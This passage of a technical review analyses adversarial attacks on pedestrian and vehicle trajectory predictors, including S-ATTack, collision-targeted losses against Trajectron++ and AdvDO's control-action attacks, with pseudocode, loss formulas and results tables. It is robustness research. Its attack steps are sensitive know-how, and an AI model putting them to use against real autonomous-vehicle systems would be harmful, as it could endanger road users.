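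The second is the perturbation bound. The pseudocode replaces each offset with min(Rᵢⱼ, ε), which limits only positive offsets. With ε = 0.2 m, an offset of −0.5 m would remain unchanged. According to the text, the algorithm projects R onto a range of ε on either side of the observed history, which requires max(−ε, min(Rᵢⱼ, ε)). The published averages are not enough to confirm that the experiments enforced both limits, because an average below 0.2 m can still include a few larger offsets. This line is worth checking first when reusing the released code.

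The pseudocode also has no line that updates W, although soft attention needs one. A version that follows the text would run like this:

1. Set R to zero. For soft attention, give every target the same weight.
2. Add R to A's observed history and run the predictor on the whole scene.
3. Compute D. If any entry is below γ, stop and return the altered history.
4. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to R, including the effect of R on the neighbours' forecasts.
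5. Replace R with R − α times the gradient.
6. Limit every coordinate of R to the range from −ε to ε. To bound the length of each offset instead, shrink any offset longer than ε to length ε.
7. For hard attention, pick the new smallest entry of D. For soft attention, take a descent step on W and return it to non-negative weights that add up to 1.
8. Repeat from step 2, up to 100 times.

The gradient of ‖R‖_F doesn't exist at R = 0, where the search begins, so an implementation has to define it there, for example as zero. If the search finds no collision, one may still exist within ε, since another starting point might lead to it.

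### How much soft attention adds

Saadatnejad and colleagues tested each loss on D-Pool, which had the lowest collision rate of their six predictors before the attack. The rates below are shares of test cases, and the average perturbation is the average distance the attack moved each past point.

| Attack on D-Pool | Collision rate | Average perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 0 |
| Random noise | 17.6% | 0.199 m |
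| No attention | 44.7% | 0.179 m |
| Hard attention | 84.8% | 0.041 m |
| Soft attention | 88.0% | 0.042 m |

Most of the gain comes from choosing a target at all. Hard attention adds 40.1 percentage points to the no-attention rate. Soft attention adds another 3.2, which cuts the remaining failures by about a fifth, from 15.2% of cases to 12.0%.

Soft attention was also meant to find smaller perturbations, but its average across all cases was 0.042 m, compared with 0.041 m for hard attention. It did find a smaller one in one illustrated case, where it chose a more distant collision point and needed an average offset of 0.014 m. Hard attention needed 0.04 m in that case, and the attack without attention failed even with 0.155 m. The additional cases that soft attention solved may have needed larger perturbations, which would raise its average and hide reductions in other cases. Comparing the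 two methods only on cases where both succeed would settle this.

The difference in success rate is also small enough to need an error estimate. With 1,000 independent cases for each attack, sampling error alone would give a margin of about ±3 points. Comparing the attacks case by case would narrow that margin, but several cases can come from the same scene, which would widen it. I would treat hard attention as the standard attack and soft attention as a second attempt that takes little compute, and count a case as vulnerable if either succeeds. Restarting hard attention from the second- and third-nearest targets might recover much of the gain without the extra settings.

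The average perturbations exaggerate the gap between the no-attention loss and the other two. The no-attention loss has no penalty on R, so it does not favour small changes. Failed searches also run for all 100 iterations, and the paper's definition of the average does not exclude them. If the 55.3% of no-attention cases that failed ended with offsets near 0.2 m, they would account for about 0.11 m of the 0.179 m average.

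Random noise is a weak baseline because its figure appears to come from one draw per case, while each search can run the predictor 100 times. If a single draw had a 3% chance of causing a collision, 100 draws would have a 95% chance of causing at least one. The description of the noise is also unclear. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.2 m² in each coordinate would give an average offset of about 0.56 m, so the researchers probably clipped or rescaled it.

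### Results on six predictors

The main experiment applied soft attention to six pedestrian predictors with ε = 0.2 m and γ = 0.2 m. Social-LSTM pools the states of recurrent networks that encode each pedestrian's path, and D-Pool pools relative positions and velocities. Social-Attention weights the neighbours, Social-GAN combines max-pooling with a generative network, and Social-STGCNN uses a graph network. PECNet combines attention-based pooling with a variational autoencoder, a network that generates varied outputs from a compressed code.

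The last column gives the share of initially collision-free cases in which the attack caused a collision, which follows from the two published rates.

| Predictor | Data | Before attack | After attack | Average perturbation | New collisions among safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | TrajNet++ | 7.8% | 89.8% | 0.031 m | 88.9% |
| Social-Attention | TrajNet++ | 9.4% | 86.4% | 0.057 m | 85.0% |
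| Social-GAN | TrajNet++ | 13.9% | 85.0% | 0.034 m | 82.6% |
| D-Pool | TrajNet++ | 7.3% | 88.0% | 0.042 m | 87.1% |
| Social-STGCNN | ETH and UCY, own preparation | 16.3% | 59.1% | 0.11 m | 51.1% |
| PECNet | Stanford Drone Dataset | 15.0% | 64.9% | 0.071 m | 58.7% |

TrajNet++ is a benchmark of pedestrian recordings from several collections, here ETH, UCY and WildTrack, all prepared in the same way. Its four predictors received nine past positions, and the other two received eight. All six forecast 12 steps.

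The attack worked on every model, in at least half of the cases that were safe before it. The changes were also small. On one input that the researchers used for five of the models, the average offset needed was 0.009 m for Social-LSTM, 0.022 m for Social-GAN, 0.028 m for Social-Attention, 0.029 m for D-Pool and 0.042 m for Social-STGCNN. All are far below the 0.2 m location error that motivated the bound.

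A low collision rate on unaltered data did not indicate robustness. D-Pool had the lowest rate before the attack and the second-highest after it, while Social-STGCNN had the highest before and the lowest after. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the models, though, because the four predictors that share data differ by less than five points under attack, and Social-STGCNN and PECNet ran on different data, where neighbours may have started further apart.

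The larger average offset for Social-STGCNN may also reflect failed attacks more than a need for larger offsets to cause a collision. If the 41% of its cases that never collided ended near the bound, they would contribute about 0.08 m of its 0.11 m average.

These rates apply to a bound of 0.2 m, and a tighter bound can lower them considerably. In a retraining experiment with ε = 0.03 m, Saadatnejad and colleagues report a rate of 37.3% for the original D-Pool under attack, but they used a different test set, so the rates can't be compared directly. A tester could easily run the same cases at several values of ε and publish the rate for each.

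### Reliance on the last observed point

To find out which part of the history matters most, Saadatnejad and colleagues added random noise of less than 0.2 m to one observed point at a time and measured how much the forecasts changed. Noise at the last point had the largest effect. S-ATTack's offsets were also larger at the last few points, so the attack exploited the same sensitivity.

They call the predictors over-dependent on this point. Some dependence is reasonable, since the last position and the latest step are the best evidence of where someone is and how fast they are going. If a predictor just repeats the last step, moving only the final point by 0.2 m shifts the position forecast for 12 steps ahead by 2.6 m, and moving any point before the last two has no effect.

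A predictor could instead fit a straight line through all nine points. The same 0.2 m shift would then move the final forecast by only 0.24 m, but the predictor would respond slowly when a pedestrian had just turned or stopped. Relying less on the last point would make this attack harder but could worsen forecasts when people change direction, so a tester should measure both effects.

The average perturbation can hide this concentration. An average of 0.042 m over nine points adds up to 0.38 m. If almost all of that falls on the last two points, each moves by about 0.19 m, close to the bound. This could look like a sudden jerk at the end of the track, which a check on speed or acceleration might catch more easily than nine offsets of 4 cm. Test reports should therefore give the perturbation at each past step as well as the average. Smoothing the history made the attack on D-Pool less successful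 but did not stop it.

### Which future steps are most vulnerable

Saadatnejad and colleagues separately tested whether collisions are easier to produce at some future steps than at others. They set two pedestrians on paths that would meet at a chosen future step. They added small Gaussian noise to the observed histories, ran the scenario 1,000 times for each step, and counted how often the predictor failed to avoid the collision. Because the noise was random, the test measures how well a predictor avoids an approaching collision without an attack.

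Both Social-LSTM and D-Pool often predicted collisions. The researchers left out the first two future steps because a model cannot change a manoeuvre instantly. Among the remaining steps, the early ones had higher collision rates, as one would expect when pedestrians have little time to react. The third step, for example, is only 1.2 seconds away.

But the rate did not fall steadily with time. Both models had vulnerable steps in the middle of the forecast, and the pattern differed between them. The researchers suggest that biases in the training data or the model structure may be the cause, but they did not test either explanation. In an illustrated crossing at the third step, Social-LSTM predicted a collision, while the rule-based Social Force model slowed the pedestrian down and avoided it.

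The test covers one simple kind of encounter, so the vulnerable steps may be different when people overtake each other or walk in a group. It also doesn't show which steps an attacker can reach most easily. To measure that, a tester could put all the weight on one future step, let the attack choose the neighbour, and repeat this for all 12 steps. This would give a separate success rate for each step, but would take about 12 times as much computation. Recording when S-ATTack's collisions occur would not be enough, because the attack chooses its own target and stops at the first success.

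### Later tests on newer predictors

The six predictors date from 2016 to about 2021. Newer models have also proved sensitive to small input changes, but the tests of those models measure different outcomes.

In the closest follow-up, *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues from the same group tested D-Pool and two newer models, AutoBot and EqMotion, on TrajNet++. In one example, projected gradient descent moved EqMotion's forecast by more than 2 m. The group then built smoothed versions, which run the predictor on 100 noisy copies of the history and take the median forecast. For these versions, they calculated a region that the forecast cannot leave if the input change stays below 0.1 m.

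At least one neighbour lay inside that region in 49% of cases for D-Pool, 53% for AutoBot and 57% for EqMotion. On unaltered inputs, the same smoothed models had collision rates of 9.0%, 9.3% and 10.6%. The 49–57% figures are upper limits on what an attacker could achieve, and a real attack might do much less. They also measure collisions with the neighbours' recorded paths, whereas S-ATTack measures collisions between two forecasts.

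The 0.1 m limit is stricter than a direct comparison with S-ATTack's 0.2 m suggests, because it applies to the square root of the sum of all squared offsets, while S-ATTack's limit applies to each point separately. An attack with D-Pool's average offset of 0.042 m per point would come to at least 0.126 m by the first measure, so the guarantee would not cover it.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, used projected gradient descent against Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MemoNet and MID. On the ETH and UCY data, they counted a forecast as safe if the best of 20 samples had an ADE of at most 2 m. ADE does not depend on where the neighbours are, so their results give no collision rate to compare with the 59% to 90% for the older models. Schumann and colleagues aim at collisions in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), but between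 vehicles and with a different contact rule.

A direct replication would need little new work. D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion already run on TrajNet++ with 9 past and 12 future steps, the same lengths as in the original attack. A tester could run hard and soft attention on all three, and check the implementation against the published 88.0% for D-Pool before interpreting the results for AutoBot and EqMotion.

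## False alarms and hidden collisions between vehicles

S-ATTack succeeds when the forecast paths of two pedestrians meet, regardless of where the pedestrians actually go. For an automated vehicle, what matters is whether the forecast matches what the other driver is about to do. Schumann and colleagues wrote separate losses for false-positive and false-negative collisions and tested both in the left-turn scenario, where a human driver turns across the path of an oncoming ego vehicle. Jeroen Hagenus's 2024 master's thesis, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, describes the same experiment, reports the same figures and sets out the formulas in more detail.

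The headline rates are about 2% for the false-positive attack, 72% for the false-negative attack, and 88% for S-ATTack on D-Pool, but each rate measures something different.

### The false-positive loss

Let Eₜ be the ego vehicle's true position at future step t, Ŷₜ the forecast for the turning car from its original history, and Ŷ′ₜ the forecast from its altered history. The predictor returns 100 sampled paths, and Hagenus averages them into one path before computing the loss. The false-positive loss is

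minₜ ‖Ŷ′ₜ − Eₜ‖ + a penalty for leaving the allowed region.

The collision term is the smallest distance between the forecast and the ego vehicle. If they are 5 m, 3 m and 4 m apart over three steps, the term equals 3 m and the search targets the second step. This resembles S-ATTack's hard attention, but the only possible collision partner is the ego vehicle, whose path cannot change in response.

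The penalty keeps the altered history near the original. It is the average of −ln(0.9 − d) over the past points, where d is each point's displacement in metres. The term for a single point is 0.11 at zero displacement, 2.3 at 0.8 m and 4.6 at 0.89 m, and it grows without limit as d approaches 0.9 m.

In some runs, the attack also had to find a real future path for the turning car that continued from the altered history and stayed within 0.9 m of the original path. Without this requirement, the altered history might leave the car unable to complete its original turn, and the predicted crash might then be correct.

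The loss uses the average of the predicted samples, but the reported collision rate counts individual samples. Suppose half the samples show the car waiting and half show it turning. Their average runs between the two, and the attack can pull that average onto the ego vehicle's path while most of the individual samples still miss it. A loss that averaged each sample's closest distance to the ego vehicle would fit the rate better.

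### The false-negative loss

Here the attack also chooses what the turning car really does after the observed history ends. Call that path Y′ₜ. The loss is

minₜ ‖Y′ₜ − Eₜ‖ + (1/T) Σₜ ‖Ŷ′ₜ − Ŷₜ‖ + the penalty on the history.

The collision term now pulls the car's real path towards the ego vehicle, while the concealment term keeps the new forecast close to the original. The concealment term is the average distance between the two forecasts over all T steps. For example, suppose the real path comes within 0.5 m of the ego vehicle and the forecast moves by 0.1 m, 0.2 m and 0.3 m over T = 3 steps. The collision term is then 0.5 m and the concealment term is 0.2 m, which add up to 0.7 m.

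*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2023) describes an attack that steers a forecast towards a path the attacker specifies. The concealment term adapts this idea, using the predictor's own forecast on untouched data as the specified path. Hagenus chose this forecast over the car's true path so that the attack would not also have to correct the predictor's ordinary errors.

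The concealment term is at its minimum of zero when the history is unchanged, because the two forecasts are then identical. Altering the history therefore helps the attack only if it leaves the car slightly better placed to hit the ego vehicle.

### Needless braking and late reactions

Schumann and colleagues made each forecast at the last moment when the ego vehicle could still stop before the intersection. A false positive then would make the ego vehicle brake hard for a car that was never going to be in its way.

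A false negative would lead the ego vehicle to keep its speed. It can still react once the other car visibly changes course, but by then it has lost the margin it needed. In the slowest combination of distance and arrival time in the data (90 m and 6 s), the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s. If it brakes at 8 m/s² but starts 0.3 s late, it stops 4.5 m past the point where braking on time would have stopped it, and it is still moving at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h) when it passes that point.

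Forecasts with the same average error can cause a false alarm, hide a collision, or do neither. A forecast that places the turning car 3 m too far back may hide a collision, while one that places it 3 m too far along the side road may not change the ego vehicle's decision.

### The experiment

The predictor was Trajectron++, trained on nuScenes and L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset. The attacks used only L-GAP. Schumann and colleagues describe the test set as 1,024 left turns by 16 drivers, who turned either in front of or behind an automated vehicle that always went straight at constant speed. The predictor received 12 past positions and forecast the next 12 at intervals of 0.1 s, so the forecast covered 1.2 s.

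The 0.9 m limit is the space on each side of a 1.7 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane.

The study compared three ways of changing the history. The first moves the past positions freely within the limit. The second, the search attack, also moves positions but scales the changes down to fit statistics of the recorded driving. The third, the control-action attack, changes the car's acceleration and steering and derives the positions from them, so that a real vehicle could follow the path. The table gives the results for control-action attacks. Each range in the table covers two ways of measuring displacement from the original history, and "final error" means an attack that maximises FDE.

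| Objective | Real future kept within 0.9 m of the original path | Predicted collision rate | ADE | Real paths that collide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 1.5% | 0.115 m | not reported |
| Average error | no | 1.4–1.7% | 0.74–1.03 m | – |
| Average error | yes | 2.1% | 0.22–0.25 m | – |
| Final error | no | 1.5–1.7% | 0.84–1.06 m | – |
| Final error | yes | 2.1% | 0.50–0.58 m | – |
| False positive | no | 2.1% | 0.33–0.45 m | – |
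| False positive | yes | 2.0% | 0.26–0.30 m | – |
| False negative | no | 1.8% | 0.11–0.12 m | 72.3% |

### The false-positive attack barely worked

The predictor produced 100 sample forecasts for each of 1,024 cases, or 102,400 in total. About 1,540 forecasts contained a collision before the attack, and 2,050 to 2,150 did after it. The same increase would result if all 100 samples switched from safe to colliding in five or six cases. The study does not report an error estimate or how many cases changed.

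The collision attack outperformed the attacks on average and final error only when the attacks ignored the car's real future. In that case, it reached 2.1%, and the error attacks reached 1.4–1.7%. When the car still had to be able to complete its turn, the error attacks reached 2.1% without aiming at the ego vehicle, and the collision attack reached 2.0%.

Schumann and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the turn. An error attack can push the forecast towards a sharper or wider turn, and a very wide turn keeps the car in its own lane, clear of the oncoming vehicle. Limiting the car's real future also limits the prediction error, so fewer forecasts become wide enough to miss the oncoming vehicle. This explanation is plausible, but the study supports it with example plots and doesn't count the wide and sharp turns.

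The collision attack's largest displacement also averaged only 0.15–0.36 m, well below the 0.9 m limit. The rising penalty, the limits on steering and acceleration, or too few iterations could have stopped it early. A tester who gets a rate this low should rerun the attack with more iterations and a larger step size before concluding that the predictor is robust.

### What the 72% measures

The false-negative result looks far more serious. Schumann and colleagues write that at least 70% of the altered paths led to a collision that the model did not predict. Whether this is a failure of the predictor depends on what the collision rate would have been without the attack, how freely the turning car could move, and what the ego vehicle did.

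The study doesn't report the baseline share of original paths that already touched the ego vehicle. That share was probably low, because unattacked forecasts were only 0.115 m from the original paths on average and just 1.5% of them collided. The original paths therefore can't have collided in anywhere near 72% of cases. L-GAP does contain some crashes, however, and a tester could count them by applying the same overlap check to the original data.

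The car's real future was also much less restricted than its past. In the control-action attack, limits on acceleration and steering applied throughout, but the 0.9 m limit applied only to the observed history. Hagenus's thesis lists the concealment term, which restricts the forecast rather than the car, as the only other restriction on the future. (Captions on three example plots in the thesis mention a limit on the future path, but the loss formula and the results table omit it.) The car could therefore leave its lane or abandon its turn. It usually has to do so to hit a vehicle it would otherwise have missed, but the result is no longer a small variation on the original manoeuvre.

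Finally, the ego vehicle continued along its recorded path at constant speed, so the 72% refers to collisions with a vehicle that did not brake or steer to avoid them. The test evaluated a single forecast and did not rerun the predictor as the turning car changed course.

The largest displacement in the observed history averaged only 0.05–0.07 m. A car that gains 0.074 m by accelerating steadily over the 1.1 s of history ends that period 0.13 m/s faster and is about 0.24 m further along 1.2 s later. The attack could also change the car's acceleration by up to 2 m/s² after the history ends, which moves the car up to 1.44 m in the same 1.2 s. Most of the movement that causes the collision therefore probably happens after the last position the predictor receives.

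The predictor received almost the same input and returned almost the same output, as a robust predictor should. The low ADE of 0.11–0.12 m is also weak evidence of accuracy here, because it doesn't measure how far the forecasts were from the path the car actually took. The paper defines ADE against the car's original path, which the car has now left, while Hagenus describes comparing the forecasts with the unattacked prediction.

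To separate the two effects, a tester could run a control that leaves the history untouched, optimises only the real future, and counts the collisions again. If 70% of paths still collide, the altered history contributed almost nothing, and the original test mostly measured how often a car can reach the ego vehicle in 1.2 s. A fall to 20% would mean that the small changes to the history matter a great deal.

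Even in the first case the test would have some value, because a predictor that samples 100 futures ought to include a few dangerous ones. Only 1.8% of the samples collided with the ego vehicle. How many real collisions were hidden depends on how many colliding samples the planner needs before it brakes, but the 1.8% average sets rough bounds. At most 3.6% of cases can have 50 or more colliding samples, so a planner that brakes only at that level would miss the collision in at least 68.7% of all cases. Up to 36% of cases could have 5 or more, so for a planner that brakes at 5, the minimum falls to about 36% of all cases. Exact counts would require publishing the number of colliding samples for each case.

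### Turning cars or standing cars?

The paper and the thesis describe the test set differently. The paper reports 1,024 left-turn trajectories. In the thesis, Hagenus selects the moments when drivers had to decide and reports that only 53 of these 1,026 cases involved a left turn, while the other 973 involved a stationary car. The totals are close and the results are identical, so both probably describe nearly the same set.

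If the thesis is right, the false-positive rate understates the effect on moving cars. If forecasts for standing cars never collide, all the collisions come from the 53 turning cars, and the attack would have raised the rate among them from about 29% to about 39%. That effect is still modest, but it is easier to take seriously than the half-point rise in the false-positive rate.

The 72%, or about 742 colliding paths, becomes harder to explain. Even if all 53 turning cars collided, 689 of the 973 standing cars would also have to collide. At the permitted acceleration, a standing car can move only 1.44 m in 1.2 s, plus the small lead from its altered history. That is enough only if most of the drivers were waiting with the front of the car almost in the ego vehicle's path.

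The similar results across attack methods also raise doubts about the overlap calculation. The false-negative rate was 74% when the attack moved positions freely, 71% for the search attack and 72% for control actions, even though the methods restrict movement very differently. In Hagenus's example of the free attack, one future point jumps towards the ego vehicle and the rest of the path stays unchanged. In the example of the search attack, the altered path does not head for a collision. One example cannot contradict an average over a thousand cases, but a tester reusing the code should check the calculation by plotting some of the paths it counts as collisions.

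Results on L-GAP can vary a lot between set-ups. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, a follow-up from the same group, reports an unattacked ADE of 0.473 m for Trajectron++ on L-GAP, about four times the 0.115 m in the earlier study. A different share of stationary cars or a longer forecast could explain the gap.

### Why one study reports 88% and the other 2%

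The table compares S-ATTack on D-Pool with the two vehicle attacks.

| | S-ATTack | False-positive attack | False-negative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to meet | forecasts of the perturbed agent and any neighbour | forecast for the turning car and the ego vehicle's true path | turning car's altered real path and the ego vehicle's true path |
| Contact rule | centres closer than 0.2 m | vehicle outlines overlap | vehicle outlines overlap |
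| Rate is a share of | test cases | sampled forecasts | test cases |
| Agents | a pedestrian and all neighbours | one car and the ego vehicle | one car and the ego vehicle |
| Horizon | 4.8 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Allowed change to the history | up to 0.2 m per point, any shape | less than 0.9 m, within steering and acceleration limits | less than 0.9 m, within steering and acceleration limits |
| Allowed change to the real future | not considered | none, or within 0.9 m of the original path | any path within steering and acceleration limits |
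| Scene | recorded pedestrian scenes | simulated left turn | simulated left turn |
| Rate before the attack | 7.3% | 1.5% | not reported |
| Rate under attack | 88.0% | 2.0–2.1% | 72.3% |

S-ATTack can use jagged histories that nobody could walk, while the vehicle attack has to obey the limits of a real car. The vehicle study's results suggest that this difference does not explain the gap. When Schumann and colleagues dropped the vehicle limits and moved positions freely, the false-positive rate was still 2.0%. The search attack had a lower rate of 1.4–1.5%, no higher than with no attack. Realistic limits greatly reduced the average error the attacks could cause but had almost no effect on the false-positive rate.

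The contact rule can't explain the gap either, because it makes a collision easier to produce between vehicles than between pedestrians. Two cars side by side count as colliding when their centres are within 1.7 m of each other, while two pedestrians must come within 0.2 m.

The length of the forecast probably matters a lot. An attack that makes an agent look 0.1 m/s faster moves a constant-velocity forecast by 0.48 m after 4.8 s, but by only 0.12 m after 1.2 s. The vehicle forecast ends at 1.2 s, the time of S-ATTack's third step. At higher speeds, the forecast may end before the ego vehicle reaches the intersection, even if it is made at the last moment when the vehicle can still stop. At 30 m/s and a braking rate of 8 m/s², the vehicle needs 56 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.9 s without braking.

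S-ATTack also has more chances to succeed. It can target a collision with any neighbour, and that neighbour's path is also a forecast, which may shift towards the perturbed agent. With five neighbours and 12 steps, there are 60 possible collisions, compared with 12 in the vehicle test.

Counting samples instead of cases could alone account for much of the difference, since every case could contain a colliding sample even if only 2% of samples collide. The published averages don't show how the colliding samples are spread across cases, so nobody can convert one rate into the other.

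The 2% is best read as the result for one predictor at one simulated intersection. A turn in front of one oncoming car offers little variety, and L-GAP may consist mostly of standing cars. The follow-up study also used control-action attacks on average error at recorded German roundabouts, where the perturbed car tries to enter ahead of the ego vehicle. With a displacement limit of 0.25 m, the attacks raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 0.116 m to 4.99 m at the roundabouts, compared with 0.473 m to 0.663 m on L-GAP. The follow-up did not measure collisions, but an attack that moves forecasts by several metres could produce a very different collision rate. In 2026 Schumann and colleagues published a journal version of the original study, which covers two predictors and several datasets and reports significant increases in collision rates.

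Several tempting comparisons are therefore invalid:

- 88% against 2% does not show that vehicle predictors are more robust than pedestrian predictors, or that realistic limits remove the problem.
- 88% against 72% compares forecasts that collide with real paths that collide.
- 2% against 72% does not show that hiding a collision is 36 times easier than inventing one, because the first is a share of samples and the second a share of real paths, with no baseline.

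Comparing the rates before and after an attack within one study is safer, because the predictor, the dataset and the measure stay the same.

A tester could make results for the two kinds of attack much more comparable by using one vehicle dataset and a forecast of several seconds. For every case that is safe before the attack, the tester would record whether the forecast touches the ego vehicle's recorded path, whether it touches the ego vehicle's own forecast, and how many of the 100 samples do so. The same run would give both S-ATTack's type of rate and the vehicle study's, and the difference between them would no longer depend on the scene or the predictor.

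## Keeping the perturbed path physically possible

S-ATTack limits only how far each past position can move. A hostile driver is more constrained, because a real car has to be able to follow the altered path. Even a small displacement can make the path impossible to drive, since speed and acceleration depend on the differences between successive positions.

### How 20 cm can imply 80 m/s²

Suppose a car travels at a steady speed and an attack moves its past positions alternately 0.2 m forward and 0.2 m back. Three successive positions p₁, p₂ and p₃, recorded Δt apart, give an estimate of the acceleration:

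a = (p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁) / Δt².

Offsets of +0.2, −0.2 and +0.2 m at three consecutive positions add an acceleration equal to 0.8 m divided by the square of the time between positions.

| Time between positions | Where it applies | Acceleration added by ±0.2 m | Alternating offset that adds 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | left-turn study of vehicles | 80 m/s² | 0.5 cm |
| 0.4 s | pedestrian benchmarks | 5 m/s² | 8 cm |
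| 0.5 s | nuScenes | 3.2 m/s² | 12.5 cm |

A top sports car can accelerate at about 10 m/s², so no road vehicle could follow the first path. The second path is odd even for a pedestrian, because someone walking at 1.4 m/s would appear to alternate between 2.4 m/s and 0.4 m/s from one step to the next.

A large displacement, however, can leave the path drivable. Shifting a car's whole history 0.9 m to the side adds no acceleration. The size of the offsets is therefore a poor guide to whether a car could drive the path.

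Impossible motion matters less if the perturbation represents tracking error, which can make a smooth walk look jagged in the data. An adversary can also interfere with perception instead of driving differently. Yu (2025) studies attacks of this kind in *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* and warns that filters can remove changes to a single point. But the path has to be drivable if the claim is that a hostile driver could carry out the attack.

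### Limits taken from recorded driving

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) added limits based on dataset statistics. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of speed, of acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and of the rate at which each acceleration changes. Every value in the altered history had to lie within three standard deviations of its mean. The checks included three unaltered points before and after the altered stretch, so that it would join the rest of the path naturally.

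The attack could shift each position on the path by at most 1 m, the space on each side of a 1.7 m wide car centered in a 3.7 m lane.

If a perturbation breaks a limit, the method shrinks every offset by the same factor. Suppose a car is accelerating at 1 m/s², the limit is 4 m/s², and the perturbation adds 6 m/s² at one point. The method halves every offset, including those at points that broke no limit, which can weaken the whole attack.

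Zhang and colleagues checked by hand that the limits were reasonable and concluded that a real car could reproduce the altered paths, although they found that the paths changed speed unusually often. A detector based only on the variance of acceleration caught 88% of the altered paths, but it also flagged 27% of normal ones.

### Changing acceleration and steering instead of positions

In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues alter the car's control actions and calculate the positions from them. Their vehicle model, the kinematic bicycle model, treats each pair of wheels as one wheel and assumes that the car doesn't skid. Its state is the position (x, y), the heading θ and the speed v. Its controls are the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is one divided by the turning radius. Each step follows four equations:

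vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ Δt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ κₜ Δt

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ cos θₜ Δt

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ sin θₜ Δt

For example, a car might be driving east at 10 m/s, with Δt = 0.1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a curvature of 0.05 per metre (a 20 m radius). After one step it is 1 m further east, its speed is 10.2 m/s and it has turned by 0.05 radians, or about 3°. The turn first affects its position one step later, when it moves 5 cm sideways.

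This prevents the zigzag from the first example. An extra 2 m/s² during a single 0.1 s step makes the car 0.2 m/s faster from then on, so it gains another 2 cm at each later step. The attack would need controls far outside the limits to pull one point forward and the next one back.

The attack has two stages because nuScenes records only two positions per second, which is too few to estimate acceleration and curvature well. The first stage reconstructs a denser path:

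1. Join the recorded positions with straight lines and place extra points along them.
2. Run the vehicle model backwards to find the controls that would produce this path.
3. Adjust the controls so that the path still passes through the recorded positions but stays within the limits for a vehicle.

The adjustment is needed because the straight lines between recorded points meet at corners. Suppose a car at 10 m/s changes heading by 0.1 radians at a recorded point, and the extra points are 0.05 s apart. The car then makes the whole turn within half a metre, which gives a curvature of 0.2 per metre and a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s². The same turn needs only 2 m/s² if it is spread over the 5 m between recorded positions.

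In the second stage, 30 steps of projected gradient descent adjust the controls. The loss rewards prediction error and penalizes coming close to other road users, straying from the original path and breaking the vehicle limits. One version, Opt-init, fixes the car's state at the start of the history, while a stricter version, Opt-end, fixes it at the last observed moment.

Two formulas in the appendix need correcting before the method is reimplemented. The heading formula uses a position's coordinates instead of the change between two positions. The penalty for breaking vehicle limits works in one direction only. With acceleration limits of −5 and 5 m/s², the penalty is 0.38 for steady speed and −0.77 for braking at 15 m/s², so it favours the impossible braking. Separate hard limits on the controls would prevent this for acceleration and curvature, but a two-sided penalty is safer.

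Schumann and colleagues use nearly the same model in their left-turn study. An attack can change acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and curvature by up to 0.05 per metre, and the total curvature cannot exceed 0.2 per metre. They also let speed become negative, because otherwise a car that rolled back a few centimetres would seem to have turned round on the spot.

Separate limits on acceleration and curvature can still allow impossible motion at speed, because sideways acceleration equals v²κ. A curvature of 0.05 per metre requires 1.25 m/s² at 5 m/s, but 11 m/s² at 15 m/s, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. Zhang and colleagues' method limits sideways acceleration directly, and a control-action attack should too.

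### What AdvDO achieved within vehicle limits

Cao and colleagues compared their attack with the statistics-based attack on all 150 nuScenes validation scenes. They also tested a corrected version of the statistics-based attack, which used real vehicle limits and restricted curvature instead of the rate of turning. The table gives the ADE in metres. The percentages are the share of altered paths that broke the curvature limit. No paths from the other attacks broke it.

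| Model | No attack | Statistical limits | Corrected limits | AdvDO, last state fixed | AdvDO, first state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, map | 1.83 | 2.34 (10%) | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 2.66 (9%) | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++, map | 1.88 | 2.53 (12%) | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 2.76 (14%) | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

With the first state fixed, AdvDO raised the error by 70% to 85% without violating the curvature limit. The method enforces that limit, so zero violations are expected, and the violation measure ignores acceleration. A second table in the paper, for errors weighted by their effect on planning, lists violation rates of 11% to 19% for the statistics-based attack on the same models.

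The corrected version had almost no effect. The violation rates alone don't show that the original attack worked only because its paths were impossible. For AgentFormer with a map, the correction removed about nine tenths of the added error, although 90% of the original paths were within the curvature limit. Some of those paths may have broken limits on acceleration.

The shrinking step is another likely cause of the near-zero effect. If a noisy recording already breaks the vehicle limits, no amount of shrinking the perturbation can satisfy them, so the attack on that scene fails. AdvDO's results show that strong attacks exist within vehicle limits, so the near-zero effect is due to a weak search rather than a robust predictor.

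AdvDO had an advantage in this comparison because its 1 m limit on displacement is only a penalty with a small weight. Moving the path by 2 m would add 0.16 to the loss. Its paths still seem to have stayed closer to the originals. The Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths, was 0.14 for AdvDO with the first state fixed and 0.25 for the statistics-based attack.

A drivable path can still represent different behaviour, such as swerving where the original car went straight. Cao and colleagues estimated this difference by measuring how much altering the car's path changed its influence on its neighbours' plans. The change was 2.33 for the statistics-based attack, and 1.34 and 1.12 for the two versions of AdvDO.

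Five licensed drivers also reviewed 50 AdvDO paths and judged an average of 2.2 of them (4.4%) to break traffic rules. That is encouraging, but the drivers were asked about rules, not whether a car could make the movement. The study reports no ratings of unaltered or statistics-based paths for comparison.

### Similar displacements, very different accelerations

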